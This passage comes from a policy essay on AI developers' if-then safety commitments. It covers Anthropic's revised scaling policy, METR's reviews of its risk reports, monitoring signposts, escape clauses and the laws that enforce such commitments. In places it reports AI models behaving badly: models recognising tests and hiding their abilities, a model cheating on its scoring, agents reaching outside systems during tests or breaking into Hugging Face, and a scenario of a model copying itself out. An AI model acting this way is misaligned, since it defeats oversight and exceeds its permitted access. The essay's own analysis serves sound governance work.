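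Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after finishing one round three days late, according to its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods, and that a longer one would avoid rushed work. This is a fair reason, because some of those tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and testing often is not much use if the tests are bad.

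A longer interval between tests requires a lower trigger. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, adding three months to the interval would mean setting the trigger about half as high.

Anthropic instead removed the numerical margin from its policy in the same revision. The first version had called for a sixfold margin in effective compute between tested models and dangerous ones. Anthropic found that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that nobody could yet predict the right size with confidence. It was right not to claim precision it lacked, but a drafter who lengthens the interval should at least say how the margin will change.

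Since October 2024 Anthropic has also stopped fixing its tests in advance. It argues that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, so it makes a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold. This lets it adopt a better test quickly, but also lets it choose which tests to emphasise after seeing the results. A monitoring plan can allow new tests and still prevent this selective emphasis by requiring the developer to run both the old and new tests on at least one model and publish both scores.

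### Risk Reports and the people who read them

Risk Reports are the part of Anthropic's policy most like the Thames reviews. In each one, the company must describe the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, where its practice departed from the previous report, and which roadmap goals it missed.

The August 2026 report shows why checking the safeguards matters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters had been off for eleven months on the contractor chats, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. No test of the model's knowledge of biology would have revealed the gap, but a daily count of the conversations that bypass the filters might have, and it would take very little effort.

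Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints part of the board. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its own models add little to the risk from other companies' models. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

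Anthropic must also arrange an external review if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, external review is required only if a report covers models past the threshold for automated research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should next time.

Anthropic has nevertheless invited METR to review several reports, beginning with a 2025 pilot on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the pilot that this risk was very low but not negligible.

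Anthropic's February 2026 report put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with an updated review. An outside reader can thus affect the content of a report without any power to block a model.

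In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models covered in August was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The disagreement over whether the threshold had been crossed matters because a warning is useful only if people recognise it in time.

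The review was also slow. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review 113 days later. A skill that doubled every 89 days would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. A careful review of confidential evidence understandably takes a while, but a trigger that depends on outside confirmation has to allow for the delay. If it doesn't, the developer should act on the first credible warning and let the reviewer confirm it afterwards.

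METR's access has since become more regular. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can require redactions in a few defined categories. For the November review, METR could also disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

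GovAI wrote that reports under the new policy still rely largely on self-reporting. The METR reviews have since reduced this problem for automated research, though Anthropic still decides how to respond to a warning. In the Netherlands, too, the experts who give the signal don't make the decision. But the Dutch government has less reason than Anthropic to dispute the signal, because it doesn't lose sales when it raises a dike.

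### Watching more than the model

In DAPP, planners track three kinds of signpost: changes in the environment, people's responses to them, and public values and beliefs. For an AI developer, the environment includes its own models, its rivals' models, and the skill of attackers. People's responses include how quickly banks or software companies improve their defences. Public values include how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits.

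Anthropic tracks attackers to some extent. Its policy lists threat intelligence, bug bounties and attempts by its own staff to break its safeguards. The roadmap goal on jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record as complete, also required it to compare its own attack methods with those of outsiders. These measurements show how well people can get past the filters, but not how many people are trying to build a weapon or how many would succeed with the model's help.

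Anthropic's policy requires it to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' only when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. Some of its other promises also depend on whether it is ahead of its competitors or whether they have strong safeguards. To keep those promises, Anthropic has to know how its competitors compare, but the policy sets no schedule for finding out.

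Outside defences are not a standard part of a Risk Report, although Anthropic may include any other factor it considers material. The policy also does not provide for asking the public how much risk it would accept. In each report, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, a judgement that depends on values as well as evidence.

Whether these omissions matter depends on how the company set its threshold. As calculated earlier, the same limit on catastrophic attacks could justify thresholds a thousand times apart, depending on how many people attempt an attack. A company that assumed few attempts when setting its threshold should watch for signs that there are more. If it has promised to apply the safeguard at a certain capability whatever attackers do, it has less need to track how many there are.

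Successful catastrophes are too rare to count, attackers hide, and each developer sees only the people who use its own models. The Dutch experts had a similar difficulty with rare floods, and their alarms for closing the storm surge barriers suggest an answer. A developer can count less serious but more common events, such as accounts it suspends for planning attacks, and ask other developers and governments for their counts. It should interpret an increase cautiously, because better detection also produces more suspensions.

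Public values are harder for a company to measure, and a survey about weapons risk might not reveal much. A more practical signpost would be a legislature or regulator setting an acceptable level of risk. The developer would then have to recalculate any threshold it had based on its own figure.

### When a test stops giving readings

Some tests become less informative as models improve. METR says its task-length measurements are unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. A measurement above that limit may show that a model is very capable, but not whether the next model is twice as capable.

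Other failures come from scoring. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. That range covers at least 13 months of progress on the trend since 2024. Only the higher estimate would trigger a commitment with a 16-hour threshold.

The monitoring plan should therefore specify in advance how to score cheating, and the right rule depends on the danger. A model that finds the answers to a programming task in a hidden file has not shown that it can write the program, but a model that breaks out of a test of hacking skill to find that test's answers may have shown the skill the test is meant to measure.

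Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, and more often exploit loopholes in tests, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their capabilities may change suddenly as they grow.

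When a model recognises that it is being tested, the result becomes less accurate, in Raso's terms. Running the test a hundred times makes the result more precise, but if the model hides its ability every time, the average is still wrong. A developer needs another kind of evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use. The Delta Programme applied a similar standard in its first assessment, judging signals by whether observations and model simulations agreed and whether there was a plausible explanation.

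Developers sometimes pause testing. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks, and internal ones briefly. Its models had reached outside systems during earlier tests because a contractor had misconfigured the test environment. The pause was sensible because the tests had become dangerous. A monitoring plan should let developers pause unsafe tests, even if that leaves a gap in the data.

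But the developer shouldn't benefit from a gap either. If nothing follows from a missing result, a company near a threshold has a reason to let its tests lapse. One solution is to assume that capability keeps growing while nobody can measure it. If *U* is the upper end of the last estimate and *d* the doubling time, the assumed value after *t* days is

*U* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

With a doubling time of 89 days, a six-week gap in testing raises the assumed value by about 40 percent. A developer whose last upper estimate was half its trigger would have 89 days to restore the tests before it had to act. The calculation is cautious if the developer has stopped improving its models, so the developer could pause training to keep the assumed value from rising. The calculation would underestimate a sudden jump.

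If no test gives a usable reading, the developer can apply the safeguard anyway. For the Afsluitdijk, Raso and colleagues advise planners to improve the signpost if no trigger value keeps both false alarms and missed warnings rare, and if they can't, to include robust measures that don't depend on a signal. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

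This fallback works well when the required action is a report or better security. It is harder to accept when the action is a long halt, because the developer might stop work on a harmless model just because there is no good test. The plan should give the developer a way to avoid or end the halt, such as an independent review of all the other evidence.

### A specimen plan

Thresholds also need revising, and the plan should specify when. Anthropic changed the wording of a threshold in April, May and July 2026. In July, it decided that the threshold for automated research would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. A company should be able to clear up real ambiguities like this one.

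The July change took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have passed an early-warning threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid a trigger, but fixed rules for revision would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

The sample monitoring plan is for the invented developer on the pathway map. The developer must have vetted access working by level 4, its threshold, and must start building it at level 2 if progress is fast. All the figures are invented.

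| Signpost | How often | Who measures it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the best model, including models in training | Monthly and before each release | Test team, with an outside evaluator each quarter | Level 1: fund vetted access. Level 2: start building it. Level 4: vetted users only |
| Share of dangerous requests that succeed | Monthly | Staff and paid outsiders | Above 1 in 1,000: withdraw the affected functions until repaired |
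| Share of traffic that the monitoring covers | Daily | Security team | Below 100 percent: stop the uncovered traffic within a day |
| Serious cyberattacks in which people used AI | Quarterly | Threat analysts, with other developers and governments | Double the number assumed: review the threshold |
| Time that software companies take to repair serious flaws | Quarterly | Outside evaluator | Up or down by half: review the threshold |
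| Level of the best model that anyone can download | Quarterly | Outside evaluator | Level 4: review the threshold and the response |

The rules for using these readings fit in a second table.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which reading counts? | The upper end of the estimate. If the test team and the evaluator disagree, the higher figure counts until they agree |
| Who acts? | The head of security starts the required work within seven days and needs no further approval |
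| Who can overrule this? | The board can order stricter measures. It can delay a measure only if the evaluator agrees, and must publish the reasons |
| What if a monthly reading is missing? | Add a third of a level for each month of training since the last one. After three months, pause training until tests resume |
| What if the model outgrows the test? | Treat it as level 4 or higher until a harder test or an independent review shows otherwise |
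| When must the developer review the threshold? | Every six months, and whenever a signpost requires it, the lead time changes or a new test replaces an old one |
| How can the threshold change? | A lower threshold applies at once. A higher one needs an outside review and applies only to models whose training has not begun |
| What stays public? | Every old threshold, the date it changed and the reason |

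Suppose the last upper estimate is level 1.4 and the tests then stop for two months while training continues. The assumed level rises to just under 2.1, so work on vetted access starts even though nobody has measured a model at level 2. If later tests show the model was still at 1.5, then, assuming fast progress, the developer has started about a month and a half early.

Of the six signposts, the first three each lead to a different action, and none of them can replace another. The last three only prompt a review, so several developers could share the cost of collecting them. The number of attacks is the least reliable signpost, because investigators may not discover for months, or ever, that an attacker used AI.

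A company is most likely to object to giving an outside evaluator a veto over delays. It may have information that the evaluator lacks, and an overly cautious evaluator could cost it a lot of money. In a weaker version of the rule, the board could decide alone but would have to publish the evaluator's objection the same day.

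## Making one trigger bind several developers

An outside evaluator with a veto can stop one company from delaying its safeguards, but has no power over that company's rivals. Flood planners seldom have this problem. The invented town's storm barrier keeps the town dry even if the next town along the coast does not build one. But a developer that withholds a dangerous model protects the public only until a rival releases a similar one, and it may lose customers and staff to that rival.

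Water authorities depend on their neighbours to some extent. The Dutch plan relies on extreme Rhine floods spilling over in Germany first, so higher German dikes could send more water to the Netherlands. The Dutch could respond by raising their own dikes, but a developer can't make up for a rival's missing filters by improving its own.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause frees a developer from its commitment if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could include one, since otherwise responsible companies might hold back while irresponsible ones rushed forward. His short version lets a developer stop keeping its commitments if someone who is not keeping them is close to building more capable models. He hoped such a situation was not imminent, because the few companies likely to lead the next generation of models had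 all shown interest in if-then commitments.

He also reproduces a stricter wording from METR. It allows a developer to continue only if it has strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and has exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. The developer must also work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. METR calls this "a dire situation". The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and accept responsibility for going ahead. A company would not make that admission lightly, although the wording does not require it to tell the public.

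Anthropic had an escape clause in a footnote from the start. GovAI reports that the first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader.

Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

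| Clause | What a rival has done | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's short version | Come close to building a more capable model outside the commitments | Nothing further |
| METR's wording | Gone ahead with comparably dangerous models | Try other remedies, seek limits on everyone, and admit that its scaling is unsafe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the United States government to regulate |
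| OpenAI, April 2025 | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, announce it, check the added risk and stay more protective |

OpenAI's clause is harder to invoke early than Anthropic's, because a rival must already have released something. But its test of added risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose the first careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point. A second company might argue, correctly, that relaxing its own safeguards would add only a tenth of a point. If ten companies made that argument, together they would add another full point. A drafter should therefore measure the combined effect of every developer using the clause.

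An escape clause is another if-then commitment, with a rival's behaviour as its "if". Like a capability threshold, it needs a signpost, a trigger and someone to do the measuring. It also needs a condition for ending the exception. METR's wording covers how a developer may leave its commitment but not when it must return, so an exception made during a dire situation could become permanent.

### Anthropic's change in February 2026

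Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause without invoking its escape clause. It worried that a careful developer might pause while others trained and released models without strong safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for, so it changed the promise in advance.

Its main reason was that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If only the careful ones stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

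When it announced the new version, Anthropic also said it had hoped that when its models reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where quick biology tests could not settle how dangerous they were. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The evidence was too ambiguous to make a convincing case that everyone else should take precautions, though Anthropic could still take them itself.

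The political climate had also turned against safety rules, and Anthropic thought some safeguards for later models might be impossible without government help. It considered defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

GovAI argued that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, the company would have had a reason to claim that its models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot. This is a good argument against a loose clause, but it is less persuasive against METR's version, which would require the company to admit that its scaling was unsafe.

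As GovAI describes it, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them in certain conditions.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
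| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" refers here to the threshold for automated research, so when Anthropic wrote the first two promises, they did not cover most of the models companies were releasing. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which row applies. In the first two rows, it has not promised to delay if it lacks evidence. Under the old clause, by contrast, it needed evidence about a rival before it could relax.

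If two leading developers adopt the second promise and both have strong safeguards, each must keep up with the other. If both have weak safeguards, they can keep the promise without improving them. The promise can therefore help maintain strong safeguards but can't bring them about. A third developer with weak safeguards and a highly capable model would release the other two from their obligation, because the condition covers every rival.

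Critics of the change mostly accepted that competition was a real problem, but they objected to what Anthropic had led people to believe. Karnofsky, who had led the development of the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure. This commenter thought Anthropic had broken a promise on which people had based career decisions.

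Karnofsky answered that anyone inventing a new kind of risk management should expect it to change dramatically. He pointed out that he had written about escape clauses and had always seen voluntary commitments as a route to regulation. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what. The first commenter did not object to Karnofsky's own writing, but did not remember employees saying that the policy applied only if other companies adopted something similar.

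This commenter also objected more generally that a company that can change its commitment at any time will pause only when its leaders think pausing is a good idea. "That's not how commitments work," the commenter wrote. A defender of the original policy replied that the plan had always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, and that Anthropic was relying on transparency instead because regulation now looked extremely unlikely. Another critic thought the company should not treat political will as outside its control. If competition was forcing it to abandon useful safeguards, it should say so loudly and call for a pause that included everyone.

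Karnofsky worries that criticism of this kind makes companies afraid to fix their mistakes. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had viewed later changes as his critics do. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the abandoned commitments as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them.

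Anthropic has a reasonable defence based on the written text. It had always said it would revise the policy, and the escape clause was in the footnotes. But a promise to pause attracts support because it seems to hold even when pausing would hurt the company. A company that wants credit for such a promise should put the exceptions beside it in the main text. Critics who want ambitious promises from companies should expect some to fail, and save their strongest objections for changes made just before a promise would have taken effect.

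### Cooperation and uncertain thresholds

Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests resembles a result from research on climate negotiations. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) put students into groups of ten and gave each student money. The students could contribute some of it to prevent a catastrophe that would cost every member a large sum. Before contributing, they could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

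In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 units, and most groups succeeded. In another, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, and the students learned the exact number only after contributing. Cooperation collapsed, although all of them would have been better off if the group had contributed enough.

To see why, take a simplified example in which each unit costs its giver $1, and each of the ten players loses $15 if the group falls short. With a known threshold of 150, a player who sees that the group will reach 149 can pay $1 to save $15. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That is worth $1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the giver, which is less than the $1 the unit costs.

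In this example, a selfish player would contribute only if there were fewer than 15 possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), and also found a dividing line. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow enough, but almost always failed when it was wider.

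In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that frontier AI has the same weakness. Developers disagree about where the unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how the others would respond, so each expects less cooperation and invests less. Mengesha writes that cooperation also collapses when the consequences of crossing a threshold are uncertain. But Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups who knew the threshold cooperated about as well when they did not know the exact size of the loss. Those groups did know that the loss would be large, and some AI developers would dispute that a loss from AI would be. Still, the finding suggests that developers need not agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be.

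The comparison with AI is closest on the number of players and the uncertainty about the threshold. About a dozen companies have published frameworks, and their tests often leave a wide range of capability in which a model might or might not be dangerous. Better tests could help a company place its own trigger and, if they narrowed that range enough, could also make rivals more willing to stop at the same point.

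Other features of the experiment match AI development less well. A student who contributed could waste money but could never make a catastrophe more likely, whereas Anthropic believes that a careful developer could make one more likely by stopping alone. The students also had the same amount of money and faced the same loss, while a leading developer has more to give up than one that is far behind. And the students played for small sums and had no shareholders. The experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold can undermine cooperation among people who want to cooperate, but they can't show how much of the competition between AI companies comes from that uncertainty.

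More hopefully, developers can choose their own trigger, whereas nature sets the climate threshold. They could agree to act when a model reaches a specific score on a specific test, even if nobody knows whether the danger begins a little above or below that score. That would remove the doubt about when each developer had to act.

Agreeing on a shared trigger would not remove the temptation to cheat. The students could also agree on a target, but in the uncertain version they still gave too little, because missing it by one unit made little difference to the real danger. A developer that went slightly past an agreed score could reason the same way. A shared trigger therefore needs a penalty tied to the score itself.

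### A registry of responses

Mengesha proposes that developers and governments file their if-then responses in a *Scenario Response Registry*, kept by a public authority, so that they can see each other's plans before a crisis. The idea draws on *robust decision making*, in which planners test a strategy against hundreds of possible futures to find where it fails, instead of choosing the best strategy for one forecast.

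An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. One might describe a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the filings, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

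In a hypothetical example, the scenario is that a rival publicly releases a model with strong hacking skills. Developer A files a plan to keep its own model restricted for 90 days. Developer B plans to lift its restrictions as soon as it loses a tenth of its customers. Developer C plans to do whatever A does, unless B lifts its restrictions first. Each plan seems fairly cautious on its own, but comparing them shows that B's decision would probably lead C to lift its restrictions too, leaving only A's in place. The authority could ask B to reconsider before any developer loses customers.

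This would especially help with escape clauses. Mengesha describes Anthropic's old clause as the right kind of mechanism because it was conditional and open, but notes that it only relaxed a commitment and did nothing to reduce the harm. In the registry, a developer would also have to say how it would limit the damage.

Companies have reasons to resist precise plans, which limit what managers can do later and leave less room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Mengesha also warns that a trigger loses credibility if it goes off too easily and lets harm build up if it goes off too late. Everyone benefits from a good plan, but the company that slows down bears the costs. Mengesha would therefore reward good filings with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they didn't act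 when their declared trigger was met.

The bond is the strongest part of the proposal but the hardest to operate, because someone has to decide whether the trigger was met, and a company with money at stake will dispute an ambiguous test. The company will also be tempted to file an easy trigger. The authority could reduce both problems by accepting bonds only for triggers that an outsider can observe, such as the public release of a model or a confirmed break-in.

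Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the filings, sensibly, because attackers could learn from them. But if the public never sees a plan, it can't tell whether the company followed it. The authority could publish each trigger and its filing date while keeping the operational details private. Even without bonds, the registry could be worth having. Mengesha's standard is whether it improves coordination compared with having no registry, and a time-stamped plan is better evidence of a company's intentions than what its employees remember saying.

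### Rating what governments can do

A government that receives these plans must also be able to act on them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* starts from this problem. Mengesha and colleagues want states to check and enforce developers' own commitments, because thresholds differ widely between companies and nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

Governments usually prepare for whatever they judge most likely or most harmful. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The national risk assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A planner who uses many scenarios can make a similar mistake if the scenarios are too alike. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States once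 used concerned terrorism.

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible. They consider loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each danger, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. If several scenarios fit a combination, they choose the most severe.

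They then describe each government capability as an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. For each pairing of capability and scenario, a rater first judges whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether it is necessary because no alternative would work. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. The scale is deliberately coarse because a few raters could not support finer distinctions.

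In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities and had no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that built 11 of the 12 would still fail, which would count against the hope that a few good laws could make up for weak commitments. But the pilot was small, and the raters were members of the research team, who consider the results tentative themselves. The method is ready for a larger trial, but it is too early to use the rankings to guide a budget.

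The most useful question about a shared trigger is how long it would take to notice the danger and act on it. A law requiring every developer to stop a dangerous model within a day would achieve little if no agency could tell within a day that the model was dangerous. A legislator could test each proposed trigger against a few scenarios like this one and ask who would notice, who would have the legal power to act, and how long that would take.

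### Laws that enforce a developer's own trigger

GovAI says the companies' frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws mostly let developers set their own thresholds, but they require developers to have a framework and, in some cases, penalize them for ignoring it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers for breaking them.

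The Act does not name a dangerous capability, but companies that sign its code of practice define levels of risk partly by what a model can do, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office, but may have to publish only a summary. It must also normally arrange for independent evaluators to test its models. Of the existing legal arrangements, the code is the nearest to an if-then commitment, although each company chooses both the threshold and the acceptable level of risk.

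California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards they apply. The law does not require an outside audit or set a threshold that would stop a release. Its strongest provision requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

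That freedom limits what California can enforce. A company that expects to cross a threshold can rewrite the threshold first, give a reason and remain within the law. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and says it will use other documents to address requirements that go beyond its scaling policy. A developer could make its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only the ones it is most confident of keeping in the document that a court might read. Legislators could prevent this by applying the duty to any safety commitment a company publishes, but some companies would then publish fewer commitments.

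New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that do not. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 nobody could yet judge how the state would enforce it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump and six technology companies signed it. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. California does not require an auditor, so the accord goes further in that respect. But if an auditor finds that a company has ignored its own threshold, the auditor can report it and nobody can impose a fine. The accord might still be useful if the auditors publish their findings and legislators later make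 the same checks compulsory.

None of these arrangements gives all developers the same trigger. Two companies can both comply with California's law even if one stops at a level of capability that the other allows. Anthropic says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It adds that countries should agree on standards of evidence so that developers and governments do not compete to offer the weakest ones. Companies would also benefit from such a regime. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer would not have to secure its model weights against rivals already bound by a credible regime.

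### Terms for a shared trigger

Until governments set a common trigger, a few developers could agree on one by contract. They would probably need approval from competition authorities, which are suspicious when rivals agree to hold back products. The terms below are for a cybersecurity threshold, and the figures are invented.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What sets it off? | A member's model passes a named test, run by an evaluator that all the members pay |
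| What must the member do? | Limit that model's hacking functions to vetted users before release |
| What if an outsider releases a comparable model? | The evaluator has 14 days to confirm it. Until then, nothing changes |
| What may members then relax? | Only limits on functions that the outsider's model already gives to everyone |
| When do the limits return? | When a member's next model is clearly more capable than the outsider's |
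| What if a member breaks the terms? | It loses a bond of $100 million, and the evaluator publishes the reason |

The fourth rule matters most, because a careless rival makes only some safeguards pointless. If anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw, a member gains little by refusing to find the same flaw. But it should still secure the weights of a more capable model and isolate its agents during training. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, better isolation at OpenAI would have helped regardless of what its competitors were doing. Most escape clauses let a developer keep or relax its safeguards only as a group. A drafter who separates them can make unconditional promises about the safeguards that work regardless of what rivals do, and apply the escape clause only to the rest.

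A bond of $100 million would not stop a company that expected to earn billions by leaving. It might deter a small breach, and the published reason would make a larger breach hard to hide. The contract also does not bind a powerful developer that refuses to join, which is why Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.
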